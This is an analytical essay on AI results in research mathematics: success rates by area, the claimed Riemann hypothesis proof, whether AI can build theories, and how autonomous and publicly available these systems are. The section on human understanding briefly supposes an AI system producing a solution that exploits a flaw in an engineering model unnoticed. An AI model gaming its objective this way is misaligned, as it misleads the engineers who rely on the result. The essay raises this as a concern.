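Even the third group is not mostly combinatorics. Four of its nine entries concern computational complexity, including the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. A fifth concerns measurements in quantum theory. The remaining four are a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture on colouring networks, a conjecture of Erdős about sums of reciprocals, a counterexample in nine dimensions to Borsuk's conjecture on cutting shapes into smaller pieces, and a claimed proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart share a colour.

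Four out of 38 is 11%, close to combinatorics' 12% share of arXiv papers. On this count, combinatorics is not over-represented at all.

Xie's sample is biased toward famous problems, which may be spread more evenly over mathematics than ordinary ones, so the other 334 families could contain far more combinatorics. The count is good evidence that AI has succeeded outside combinatorics, provided that most of the proofs are right, but it is weak evidence about whether combinatorics still has more successes than any other area.

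Neither of two counts of AI results suggests that AI mainly finds counterexamples. This matters because people often explain AI's success in combinatorics by its skill at searching for objects, and a computer can sometimes find a counterexample without much theory. Of OpenAI's 372 families, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. In the papers that Jin and colleagues studied, authors described 510 named open problems as fully resolved with AI, and 181 of these (35%) were disproofs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's total includes special cases and the authors in Jin's study described their own work.

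The results with a Lean proof do not fit the old picture either. Xie labelled the headline result as formalised in 19 of the 38 families, but did not compile the code. These 19 include a theorem about π in number theory and part of the Mahler conjectures, which compare the volume of a convex shape with the volume of its dual.

### Number theory, geometry, physics and the rest

The table lists the arXiv figures from Jin and colleagues alongside some of OpenAI's claims. Each claim appears under the arXiv category that fits it best, which is not always the heading Xie used.

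| Area | Papers with substantive AI use, March–August 2026 | Share of the area's papers | Prominent claims in the October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 397 of 3,382 | 11.7% | Counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture |
| Number theory | 135 of 1,698 | 8.0% | No zeros of the zeta function with real part above 7/8 |
| Logic | 34 of 498 | 6.8% | Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions |
| Group theory | 43 of 657 | 6.5% | Thompson's group F is not amenable |
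| Algebraic geometry | 95 of 1,462 | 6.5% | Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties |
| Operator algebras | 16 of 256 | 6.3% | All free group factors are isomorphic |
| Geometric topology | 31 of 569 | 5.4% | Hilbert–Smith conjecture in every dimension |
| Category theory | 8 of 216 | 3.7% | None among Xie's 38 |
| Algebraic topology | 13 of 366 | 3.6% | Kervaire invariant problem at the prime 3 |
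| Optimisation and control | 73 of 2,554 | 2.9% | None among Xie's 38 |
| Symplectic geometry | 4 of 167 | 2.4% | Counterexample to the nearby Lagrangian conjecture |
| Partial differential equations | 67 of 3,035 | 2.2% | Relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations in three dimensions |
| Mathematical physics | 17 of 817 | 2.1% | Area law in two dimensions |
| Dynamical systems | 22 of 1,166 | 1.9% | Uniform bounds for Hilbert's sixteenth problem |

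Mathematicians in symplectic geometry, mathematical physics and dynamical systems (the bottom rows) rarely reported using AI for the mathematics itself. A few weeks later, OpenAI claimed prominent results in all three areas, so low use by specialists is weak evidence that AI cannot do the work.

#### Number theory and logic

AI's record is strongest in number theory, even without the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a region that gets thinner further up the plane. OpenAI's 199-page paper rules them out wherever the real part is above 7/8. The mathematician Tim Santens called this "a result that I thought was complete science fiction" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved six weeks later, implies OpenAI's theorem, so the theorem is true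 even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake.

Another paper is about how closely fractions can approach π. The fraction 355/113 differs from π by about 0.00000027, which is less than 1/113³. OpenAI claims that for any exponent k above 2, such as the 3 in this example, only finitely many fractions p/q differ from π by less than 1/qᵏ.

In logic, the main claim is about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The problem is whether one algorithm could decide, for any polynomial equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, and OpenAI's paper claims that none can do it for fractions either. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, both in number theory and both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote about them. An error in the proof of either result would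 also invalidate the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem.

#### Algebra and operator algebras

OpenAI had already claimed results here in August, when it announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One was the existence of a non-sofic group, which is a group that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate arbitrarily closely. All ten results came with Lean proofs. But specialists who read the papers complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without proper citation, Scientific American reported.

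This complaint affects how AI compares with mathematicians, not whether the theorems are true. Solving a problem that specialists had nearly solved is weaker evidence than solving one on which they had made no progress. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

The October claims in operator algebras go further. One is that all free group factors are isomorphic, which means that these infinite-dimensional structures are mathematically the same even though they are built from groups with different numbers of generators. The question dates from the 1940s, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

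#### Algebraic geometry and topology

Some AI results in algebraic geometry impress outsiders more than specialists. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture leaves open the two-dimensional case, which Liu writes is the one experts mostly care about.

Liu also reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, even with an expert guiding it. Pharos, a system of agents that Liu helped build, ran on the same model and found a new proof by itself in 20 hours. An AI failure in one area may therefore have more to do with how people set up the system than with the area.

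In geometry, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript written by an internal version of Claude under his direction on 23 August. It contains a proposed answer to Heinz Hopf's 1947 question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly a consistent way of describing it locally with complex numbers. A Lean formalisation existed by November, when experts considered the construction plausible but were still examining it.

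The October release added claims in several kinds of topology, including the Hilbert–Smith conjecture, which restricts the groups of symmetries that a space can have. OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335 both use a favourite trick of Roman Sauer's, which is to replace a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Both solutions cite two papers that relied on the trick, one of them Sauer's. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said the two problems were as far apart as they could be. His account suggests that a model can apply a method across areas, which would help most where specialists seldom read each other's work.

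#### Analysis and mathematical physics

thezvi quotes Isaac Kim, a specialist in quantum information, who found "a shocking list of problems" from his own field in the release. He named five, starting with the area law in two dimensions. This is the claim that in certain flat quantum systems, the entanglement between a region and its surroundings grows with the length of the region's border, rather than with the area inside it. Another is about the Haldane gap, a minimum amount of energy needed to excite a chain of quantum magnets. Only 17 papers in mathematical physics had reported substantive AI use in the five and a half months up to 20 August.

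Partial differential equations have a similarly low rate of 2.2%, although some of the year's most widely reported results were about fluids. Some of the evidence in this area comes from a released model. Shortly before OpenAI's release, Meta said that its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems in fields such as probability and differential equations. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the model worked through an ordinary chat window.

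### Areas with little evidence

Category theory is the clearest example of an area where nobody has reliable evidence either way. None of Xie's 38 families is mainly about it, but it accounts for just 0.8% of arXiv papers. If Xie had picked 38 results at random in proportion to each area's papers, the sample would have contained no category theory 74% of the time. Eight of the area's 216 papers reported substantive AI use. At the average rate, about 12 would have, and the difference could easily be chance.

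Optimisation and control, which covers planning problems and the steering of systems, is much less likely to be missing from Xie's list by chance. It has 9% of arXiv papers, so a random sample of 38 would miss it only about one time in forty. Its rate of AI use, 2.9%, is also clearly below average. It is probably missing because much of the area develops and improves methods, and there are fewer famous conjectures to settle. Statistics theory is missing too.

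A count of solved conjectures doesn't show that AI is weak in these areas. It leaves out other work that can be excellent research, such as a faster method for a planning problem or a new definition in category theory.

There is even less evidence for finer divisions. If OpenAI had spread 4,000 problems evenly over the 529 second-level classes of the Mathematics Subject Classification, each class would have received seven or eight. Even if the model were equally good in every class, with a 372 in 4,000 chance of success on each problem, nearly half of the classes would contain no successes.

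### Why counts by area mislead

OpenAI has published the total number of problems it posed, but not how many came from each area, so a high number of successes in one area could mean either that the model is strong there or that it had more attempts. For example, if OpenAI posed 1,000 problems in combinatorics and 50 in category theory, and the model solved 9.3% of each, it would have 93 results in combinatorics and about 5 in category theory.

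The overall rate of 372 in 4,000, or 9.3%, gives an idea of how little an empty area means. If each problem has a 9.3% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of no success in an area is 0.907 multiplied by itself once for every problem posed:

| Problems posed in the area | Chance of no success at 9.3% | Chance of no full solution at 5.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 55% |
| 40 | 2% | 9% |

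The last column uses only the 234 full solutions. An area with no full solutions is unsurprising if only ten problems were posed in it. If forty were posed, having none would start to suggest that the area is harder than average for the model, although a few areas would still be likely to have none if there were dozens with forty problems each.

These percentages are rough because the 372 families are not an exact count of correct answers. According to International Business Times, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too. Some of the published proofs may be wrong, which would mean the true rate is lower. The rate also depends on which problems are tested. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how hard each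 set of problems was.

For most other AI results, even the total number of attempts is missing. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI announced its ten results in August, it did not say on how many other problems the model had spent a similar amount without finding a solution. The spread of Anthropic's best-known results over areas depends largely on what one number theorist, Alpöge, decided to try. Alpöge announced or helped announce the Hadamard matrices, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

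Sorting results into areas is also partly arbitrary. Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a question in combinatorics, but OpenAI's model disproved it with tools from algebraic number theory, so the result could be counted under either area. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions could go under logic or number theory, and Xie chose number theory. With only a few prominent results per area, these choices can determine which areas appear to have none.

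OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how many problems were posed and solved in each area. Even then, if AI solved none of 40 problems in an area, its true success rate there could still be up to about 7%. That result also would not show that the area's specialists were ahead, since they had not solved any of those 40 problems either.

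## Definitions, conjectures and theories

OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems behind the October release, so people had already done part of the research by choosing the questions. Litt's market also requires AI to produce definitions and conjectures. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, several mathematicians said they did not expect AI to be good at building theories, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. They may be right, but there is little evidence, partly because nobody has found a good way to score this kind of work.

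### What makes a definition good

A definition is neither true nor false, so no proof can show that it is right. Mathematicians judge it by the theorems it leads to. For example, they exclude 1 from the primes so that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order. If 1 counted as prime, 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem would be false.

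Some definitions make a theorem work in a setting where it had failed. In the 1840s, number theorists were struggling with larger number systems in which unique factorisation fails. One such system consists of the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. Here 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Ernst Kummer worked around this kind of failure with what he called ideal numbers. In 1871 Richard Dedekind replaced them with ideals, which are infinite sets of numbers that one can multiply much like single numbers. In systems like the one above, every nonzero ideal factors into prime ideals in exactly one way. Dedekind's contemporaries could see that ideals restored unique factorisation, but they could not have known how much of the next century's algebraic geometry would depend on them.

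Bessis describes a smaller case from his own career. In a 2006 preprint, he rebuilt part of the specialised subject of Garside theory on slightly more general axioms. Once he had the right definitions, the main theorem was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework to express it. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but other mathematicians have cited it dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its language. Bessis also used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, in a paper that the *Annals* published in 2015. He considers the definitions the better work, although settling the conjecture made his reputation. Anyone who had judged the preprint in 2006 only by how hard its proofs were would have missed most of its value.

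The delay makes AI harder to judge in 2028. If a system proposes a definition in mid-2027, mathematicians will have had about a year to use it when Litt's market closes. Litt will have to rely on specialists' first impressions, which are less trustworthy than checking a proof.

### Conjectures and research taste

Conjectures are easy to produce in bulk. "The sum of the first n odd numbers, plus 5, is n² + 5" is true and has probably never appeared in print, but it isn't useful. A good conjecture is plausible without being obvious, and other results follow from it. The Riemann hypothesis is valuable even without a proof, because mathematicians have derived many other theorems from the assumption that it is true. A computer can search the literature to see whether a conjecture is new, and a proof or counterexample can eventually settle whether it is true, but neither check measures how interesting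 it is.

Mathematicians call the ability to recognise this in advance "taste". Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes a similar ability, mathematical judgment, as telling a correct but boring result from one that could change a whole area. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, mathematicians develop taste by struggling with open conjectures, and the same struggle produces new conjectures.

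Asking the right question can be harder than answering it. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. As a simplified example, suppose we know that exactly one of an image's 100 pixels is lit. Measuring every pixel takes 100 measurements, but two are enough. The first is the sum of all the brightnesses, say 3. The second multiplies each brightness by its pixel's position before summing, and gives 51. The lit pixel must be at position 51 ÷ 3 = 17, with brightness 3. The arithmetic is easy once someone has asked how few measurements are enough when most of the image is empty. The mathematician believes current AI would not have known to ask such a question, but offers no test of this.

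AI and its users may be choosing problems unimaginatively. Litt noticed that three groups had found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously, at least two of them with AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic kept reproducing each other's results. But people chose many of these targets, and well-known problems attract many researchers, so the duplication may have little to do with how the models choose problems.

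Experiments from 2025 tested much simpler abilities than inventing a good research question. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda et al., 2025) had a language model write new statements in Lean, starting from 40 files in Mathlib. Of the 12,289 statements the model produced, 3,776 (31%) were valid Lean and too hard for a standard automatic proof command. This filter removes nonsense and trivial statements, but not conjectures that nobody would care about.

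Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied taste more directly in *A Matter of Interest*. They compared language models' ratings of how interesting mathematics problems were with those of crowd workers and International Mathematical Olympiad contestants. Many models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, but they did not reproduce the spread of human opinion, and the reasons the models gave matched people's only weakly. Neither experiment compared AI with professional mathematicians, so neither shows how close AI is to Litt's standard.

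### The case that AI falls short

In his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, Litt asked whether a language model could invent the notion of a scheme or a perfectoid space, two of the most influential definitions in modern mathematics. Marginal Revolution quotes the passage.

Alexander Grothendieck introduced schemes around 1960. Until then, algebraic geometers had mostly studied the set of points that satisfy an equation, which loses some information. For example, the line y = 0 touches the parabola y = x² at a single point, where x² = 0. The equation x = 0 gives the same set of points. But a slightly higher line, y = 0.01, crosses the parabola at two points, x = 0.1 and x = −0.1, so the point of contact is two points that have merged. A scheme keeps the information that they merged. Schemes also allow geometric arguments about the whole numbers, which form a scheme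 with a point for each prime and one extra point.

Perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced in 2011, connect two kinds of number system. In one kind, adding 1 to itself never gives 0, while in the other, adding p copies of 1 gives 0 for some prime p. Some problems are easier in the second kind, and perfectoid spaces let mathematicians move them there and bring the answers back. In the paper that introduced these spaces, Scholze also used them to prove cases of an existing conjecture, so specialists could soon see that they were useful.

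Right after naming these examples, Litt asked "Could I? Could you?" and called the bar obviously high. He also doubted that any part of mathematical research is permanently closed to models. Others use theory-building to argue that AI is still behind, and the argument has three premises:

1. Research in mathematics includes building theories as well as solving problems.
2. AI systems have recombined known ideas but have not created a new theory.
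3. Developers train these systems on answers that a program can check, and no program can check whether a theory is good.

If all three are true, solving more problems will not by itself make AI better than mathematicians at research. A conclusion about 2028 also requires assuming that nothing important changes before then.

### How much theory most mathematicians build

Theory-building is part of mathematical research, but few professional mathematicians create a major theory as Grothendieck and Scholze did. Most publish smaller inventions, such as a definition that brings several cases together or a list of questions for others to work on. Litt's market compares AI with most professionals, so a system that was better at this everyday work could satisfy it without inventing anything like schemes. In the essay he also asked about more modest feats that are closer to what his market requires,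 such as making an interesting new definition or asking the right question.

The stronger claim, that AI will surpass all human mathematicians, includes the few who build major theories, so schemes and perfectoid spaces are a fair standard for it. One test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1955 and see whether it came up with schemes. The model couldn't copy the answer, but there may be too little text from that period to train a strong model, and a failure might only show that the training data was poor.

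Some mathematicians expect people to keep this part of the work. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal this year, told Understanding AI that mathematicians will supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. As AI gets stronger, he said, mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail. Soha's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học* reports that Tao, in a talk at Harvard, urged mathematicians to concentrate on posing questions and explaining theorems, which he considers human strengths.

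Deng's prediction may be accurate about how mathematicians will work, but it's a poor basis for comparing them with AI. If everything AI learns to do is then treated as a technical detail and no longer counts, AI can never surpass people at mathematics. A fair comparison needs a fixed list of tasks.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in the same year and is joining OpenAI's safety team, sees theory-building as the latest in a series of supposed limits on AI. He told Understanding AI that people said AI would speak but never do mathematics, and then that it would solve contest problems but never do research. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can never do. But past success may be less of a guide to theory-building, because the most recent successes were on problems whose solutions someone can check, and theories can't be checked in the same way.

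### Whether AI has created a new concept

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, August 2026) sorts AI's results into two groups: counterexamples to statements people had tried to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture, and applications of known techniques to problems where experts had not thought of using them. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture belongs to both groups, because it is a counterexample that relied on algebraic number theory. The essay argues that an expert in that theory had no reason to look for the counterexample, but would probably have found it if they had. It concludes that AI had not yet built a substantial new framework to solve a problem.

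This was a reasonable summary of the evidence in August, and Litt's view was similar. *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview posted on 1 September, reports that he thinks models still struggle with theory-building and with finding the right questions. Both assessments need re-examining after the autumn results. OpenAI's October theorem about the zeta function still seems to fit them. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says its proof uses many things people had toyed with but had not put together (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). It is less clear whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits, since Keating's first impression was that it uses "completely different ingredients".

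Before that proof appeared, Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt* reported Litt's view that problems like the Riemann hypothesis need new mathematical ideas of a kind that models had shown no sign of producing. Many other mathematicians had assumed the same. Either the work of Alpöge and Claude contains such ideas, or the Riemann hypothesis did not need them. If it did not need them, people have overestimated how much new theory the hardest problems require. Theory-building would then be less of an obstacle to solving problems, but AI would still have to do it to satisfy Litt's criteria.

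The possible new idea is the use of a chain of theta lifts where Stepanov used repeated zeros. Theta lifts and Stepanov's argument both date back about half a century, but a combination of known tools can still lead to a new theory. Dedekind built his ideals from sets of numbers and multiplication, which were already familiar. They became a theory because other people could use them on problems he had never considered.

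By the same test, this proof will have contributed a concept if mathematicians start using chains of theta lifts on other problems. A first sign would be a proof for the wider class of L-functions that Alpöge expects the method to reach. But the chain may disappear as people simplify the argument. Defector reports that they have already cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 300,000, and to 76,000 with extreme compression. At ten seconds a line, reading 300,000 lines would still take more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof builds theory and how much uses existing techniques.

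Alpöge says he brought the proof to the right setting before Claude pulled ahead, so he did some of the conceptual work that, according to the argument against AI, only people can do. Any new concept in the proof would therefore not be Claude's alone, and the proof is better evidence about what the two can do together than about what Claude could have invented by itself.

Another possible case is OpenAI's claim, on 26 October, that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe particles, but nobody had constructed the mathematical object behind it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until the proof is public, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correct or whether its construction introduces new concepts.

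### What training rewards

Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* closely links AI's abilities to questions with easily checked answers. Training on such questions can discourage good definitions. Suppose a definition takes 5 pages to set up and shortens each of ten later proofs by 2 pages, saving 15 pages overall. If training rewards short proofs and scores each one separately, it penalizes the definition for making a single proof 3 pages longer.

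One remedy would be for developers to grade the ten proofs together and reward the system for making the whole collection shorter. A program can do this, since it only has to check the proofs and count their total length. Length is an imperfect measure of a definition's value, and a system might learn to compress proofs until nobody could read them. Still, training in this way can reward at least part of what makes a definition useful.

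Another approach is to score the concepts themselves. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas et al., 2025) describes a program that forms new concepts from simple ones, then states and proves theorems about them. A language model wrote and gradually improved formulas for scoring how interesting each concept was. The program rediscovered more of elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields with these formulas than with ones written by hand. The researchers could recognise success because they already knew which concepts mattered, but no such list exists for concepts that have yet to be invented.

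Direct rewards may not be necessary. The Schneier essay points out that nobody specifically designed AI's current mathematical abilities, which emerged as models became more capable. Human mathematicians also build theories for little reward. Bessis jokes that in his profession definitions are worth zero points and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. But people who build theories usually want to understand something, and it is unclear what would take the place of that desire in a model's training.

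None of this settles whether AI will build theories by 2028. Greg Burnham, who studies AI's abilities at Epoch AI, thinks the evidence fits equally well with AI stalling short of fundamentally new ideas and with AI reaching them as training grows. The guess in the Schneier essay is that AI will manage this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later", which could mean months, years or decades.

In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt imagines models taking over theory-building and conjecture-making from 2029. On that schedule, AI would miss both the July deadline of his market and the end of 2028. The story is not a prediction, and he wrote it for a workshop that took superhuman AI as its premise. But even though he finds this future easy to imagine, he placed theory-building after cheap and effective formalisation, which arrives in 2028 in the story.

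### Whether mathematics needs human understanding

If AI produced excellent definitions and conjectures, some mathematicians would still object to calling this success, because they think the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it. Their objection would remain even if AI could do everything that mathematicians do.

Bessis distinguishes "official math", in which people derive theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuition they use to understand and extend official math. In his view, theorems matter because of their effect on human minds. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University applied a similar standard to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

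Tao gave his version of the argument in his lecture at the July congress. He said that mathematicians work for many reasons and rarely had to choose between them. Solving a hard problem usually meant understanding it better and gave others something to build on. AI can now produce a solution without these other benefits. In September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

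Tao was harsher on the podcast Hard Fork on 27 November, where he said that the companies treat proofs as an unwanted by-product of training, a "pile of toxic waste" on which they do minimal cleanup (Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*). He complained that the models cannot explain their proofs, but he did not dispute that they solve open problems. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him as saying that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did on the Riemann hypothesis. That judgment may not last if people now work out a clear account of the proof.

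Proofs that leave other mathematicians behind were a problem before AI. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He explained his ideas less well than he proved his theorems, and other mathematicians abandoned the subject. Thurston later concluded that people want personal understanding more than they want answers. Nobody would say that he wasn't doing mathematics, or that he was worse at it than the people who left. By the same reasoning, an AI system could surpass mathematicians and still be bad for mathematics.

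Human understanding also has practical value. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that we cannot keep the useful answers and discard the explanations, because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out which questions they need to ask. Tao makes a related point about power grids, air traffic control and chip design in ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*. An AI system might find a solution that is perfect in a mathematical model because it exploits a flaw in the model, and engineers who did not understand the problem might not notice, even if they had a correct proof, since the proof would be about the wrong model.

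Not everyone expects understanding to decline. Litt's essay takes its title from an imagined library that holds a proof of every theorem, along with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. He thinks mathematicians would be delighted and would immediately start asking questions and working through the answers. According to Understanding AI, Timothy Gowers fears a vastly larger literature with no community of experts who understand it, and Litt's library would be closer to that if it had no guides.

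Researchers can test whether AI can be a good guide. They could give graduate students either a specialist's explanation of a new proof or an AI system's, and a month later ask both groups to adapt the argument to a problem neither explanation mentions. If the students who read the AI's version did better, AI would have an advantage in producing understanding too. If only a person's own understanding counts as mathematics, however, AI cannot surpass mathematicians by definition.

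## Autonomy, public access and cost

Litt's criteria require publicly available tools and very little human input. The claim could therefore fail even if a system were better than every mathematician at proofs and definitions, because people might be doing too much of the work or the company that built the system might keep it private. Cost is not among the criteria, though it also affects the comparison.

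### How much people still do

People can leave more or less of a research project to an AI system:

| Role of the AI | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Chooses the problem, plans the work and corrects mistakes | Carries out tasks such as a calculation or part of a proof |
| Collaborator | Chooses the problem and the general approach | Contributes major ideas and works out much of the proof |
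| Solver | States the problem | Finds the whole proof |
| Independent researcher | Names a subject at most | Chooses the questions, answers them and judges which answers matter |

A solver is autonomous in the usual sense, but it may not satisfy Litt, whose market also covers conjectures.

#### Everyday use

Abhishek Saha uses AI as an assistant. He spent a full day directing GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that he had chosen and that would previously have taken him weeks. In posts that The Decoder quotes, he says he increasingly plays the conductor "rather than doubling up as the whole orchestra".

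An assistant may need close supervision, as ChatGPT did when Ernest Ryu checked each of its proofs.

Software can take over the job of checking a model's draft proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which several agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently on the same proof. After each round of edits, Lean tries to compile the draft, and the agent uses any error message to decide what to change, so nobody has to read the failed drafts. A model that could only assist a mathematician can therefore solve problems on its own without getting any better at mathematics, as long as the problems can be stated in Lean.

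On two occasions, GPT 5.6 Pro, an ordinary product, solved a problem at its first attempt after Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had spent considerable time on it. Gowers also contributed by choosing the problems, since an experienced mathematician tends to pick questions that are worth answering and might be within reach.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude collaborated. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge was still trying various approaches on 20 October, two weeks into the work. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when a combination of several methods worked.

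Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's full remark, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He was describing only the end of the six weeks of work, when Claude was probably doing most of the mathematics, including parts outside his expertise.

He chose the problem and the approach. In August, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when Anthropic asked it to, which suggests that his steering mattered. This is weak evidence, though, because he may have had a stronger version of Claude in the autumn. To test whether his steering mattered, Anthropic could give the version he used only the statement of the hypothesis, with no internet access because the proof is now public.

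#### The October release

OpenAI describes its October model as a solver. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to the Free Press Journal, the theorem about the zeta function and the case of the Hodge conjecture were among the exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, and people edited the zeta paper to make it readable.

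Outsiders cannot check most of this. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Without the other prompts, outsiders cannot tell whether the model received only the statement of a problem, a sketch of the solution, or something in between. Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the Riemann proof, said that people should treat claims about solving problems with one prompt and one agent as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

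The missing prompts may well contain no mathematical help. OpenAI published the prompt behind an earlier proof in July, and Sutherland said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of it was meant to make the model put in enough effort. It also included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Instructions like these contain no mathematics, so a proof found with them still counts as autonomous. But in February, according to The Sociable, mathematicians with relevant expertise worked alongside OpenAI's models on the First Proof problems, even though the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

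It is also unclear who chose the October problems. OpenAI says that it posed about 4,000 of them. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of an independent researcher's job, and OpenAI has left out evidence in its own favour. People still decided which results were significant enough to publish.

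Choosing a target can be a large part of the work. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that it started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. Even without details, such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a solution exists and is within reach. Something similar happened after OpenAI announced its ten results in August. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two models already on sale, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved one of the ten, the existence of a non-sofic group, in ordinary chat windows, so they could perhaps have proved it earlier if someone had asked them to.

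No case so far clearly shows an AI system doing research independently from start to finish. The best candidates are the October problems that OpenAI's model may have posed on its own, and the company could confirm or rule this out by publishing its records.

### Whether the strongest systems are public

OpenAI had not released its October model by 29 November, according to Infobae. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was "working to responsibly release the model", but gave no date. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still describing the company's next class of models as yet to come.

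The Claude version used for the Riemann proof was also internal. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) calls it a research version, and nobody has reported a release since. IBTimes Australia notes that Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version he used, so outsiders might not recognise it if Anthropic later sold it under a product name.

OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Exame distinguishes it from the unreleased systems that the companies' employees are worried about, so its release did not make the October model public.

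Some mathematicians may get access before the public does. In October, OpenAI promised models and computing to researchers supported by the Simons Foundation, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor*. Litt would have to decide whether a system that only selected researchers can use is publicly available, though most people would probably say it is not.

#### What outsiders have achieved

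According to therandomarchivist, in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a sixteen-year-old who works with GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model, had 168 entries in her public catalogue on 26 November, including proofs, counterexamples and partial solutions. Lean had verified the stated results of 87 entries, and another 38 had partial formalisations, which leaves 43 with neither.

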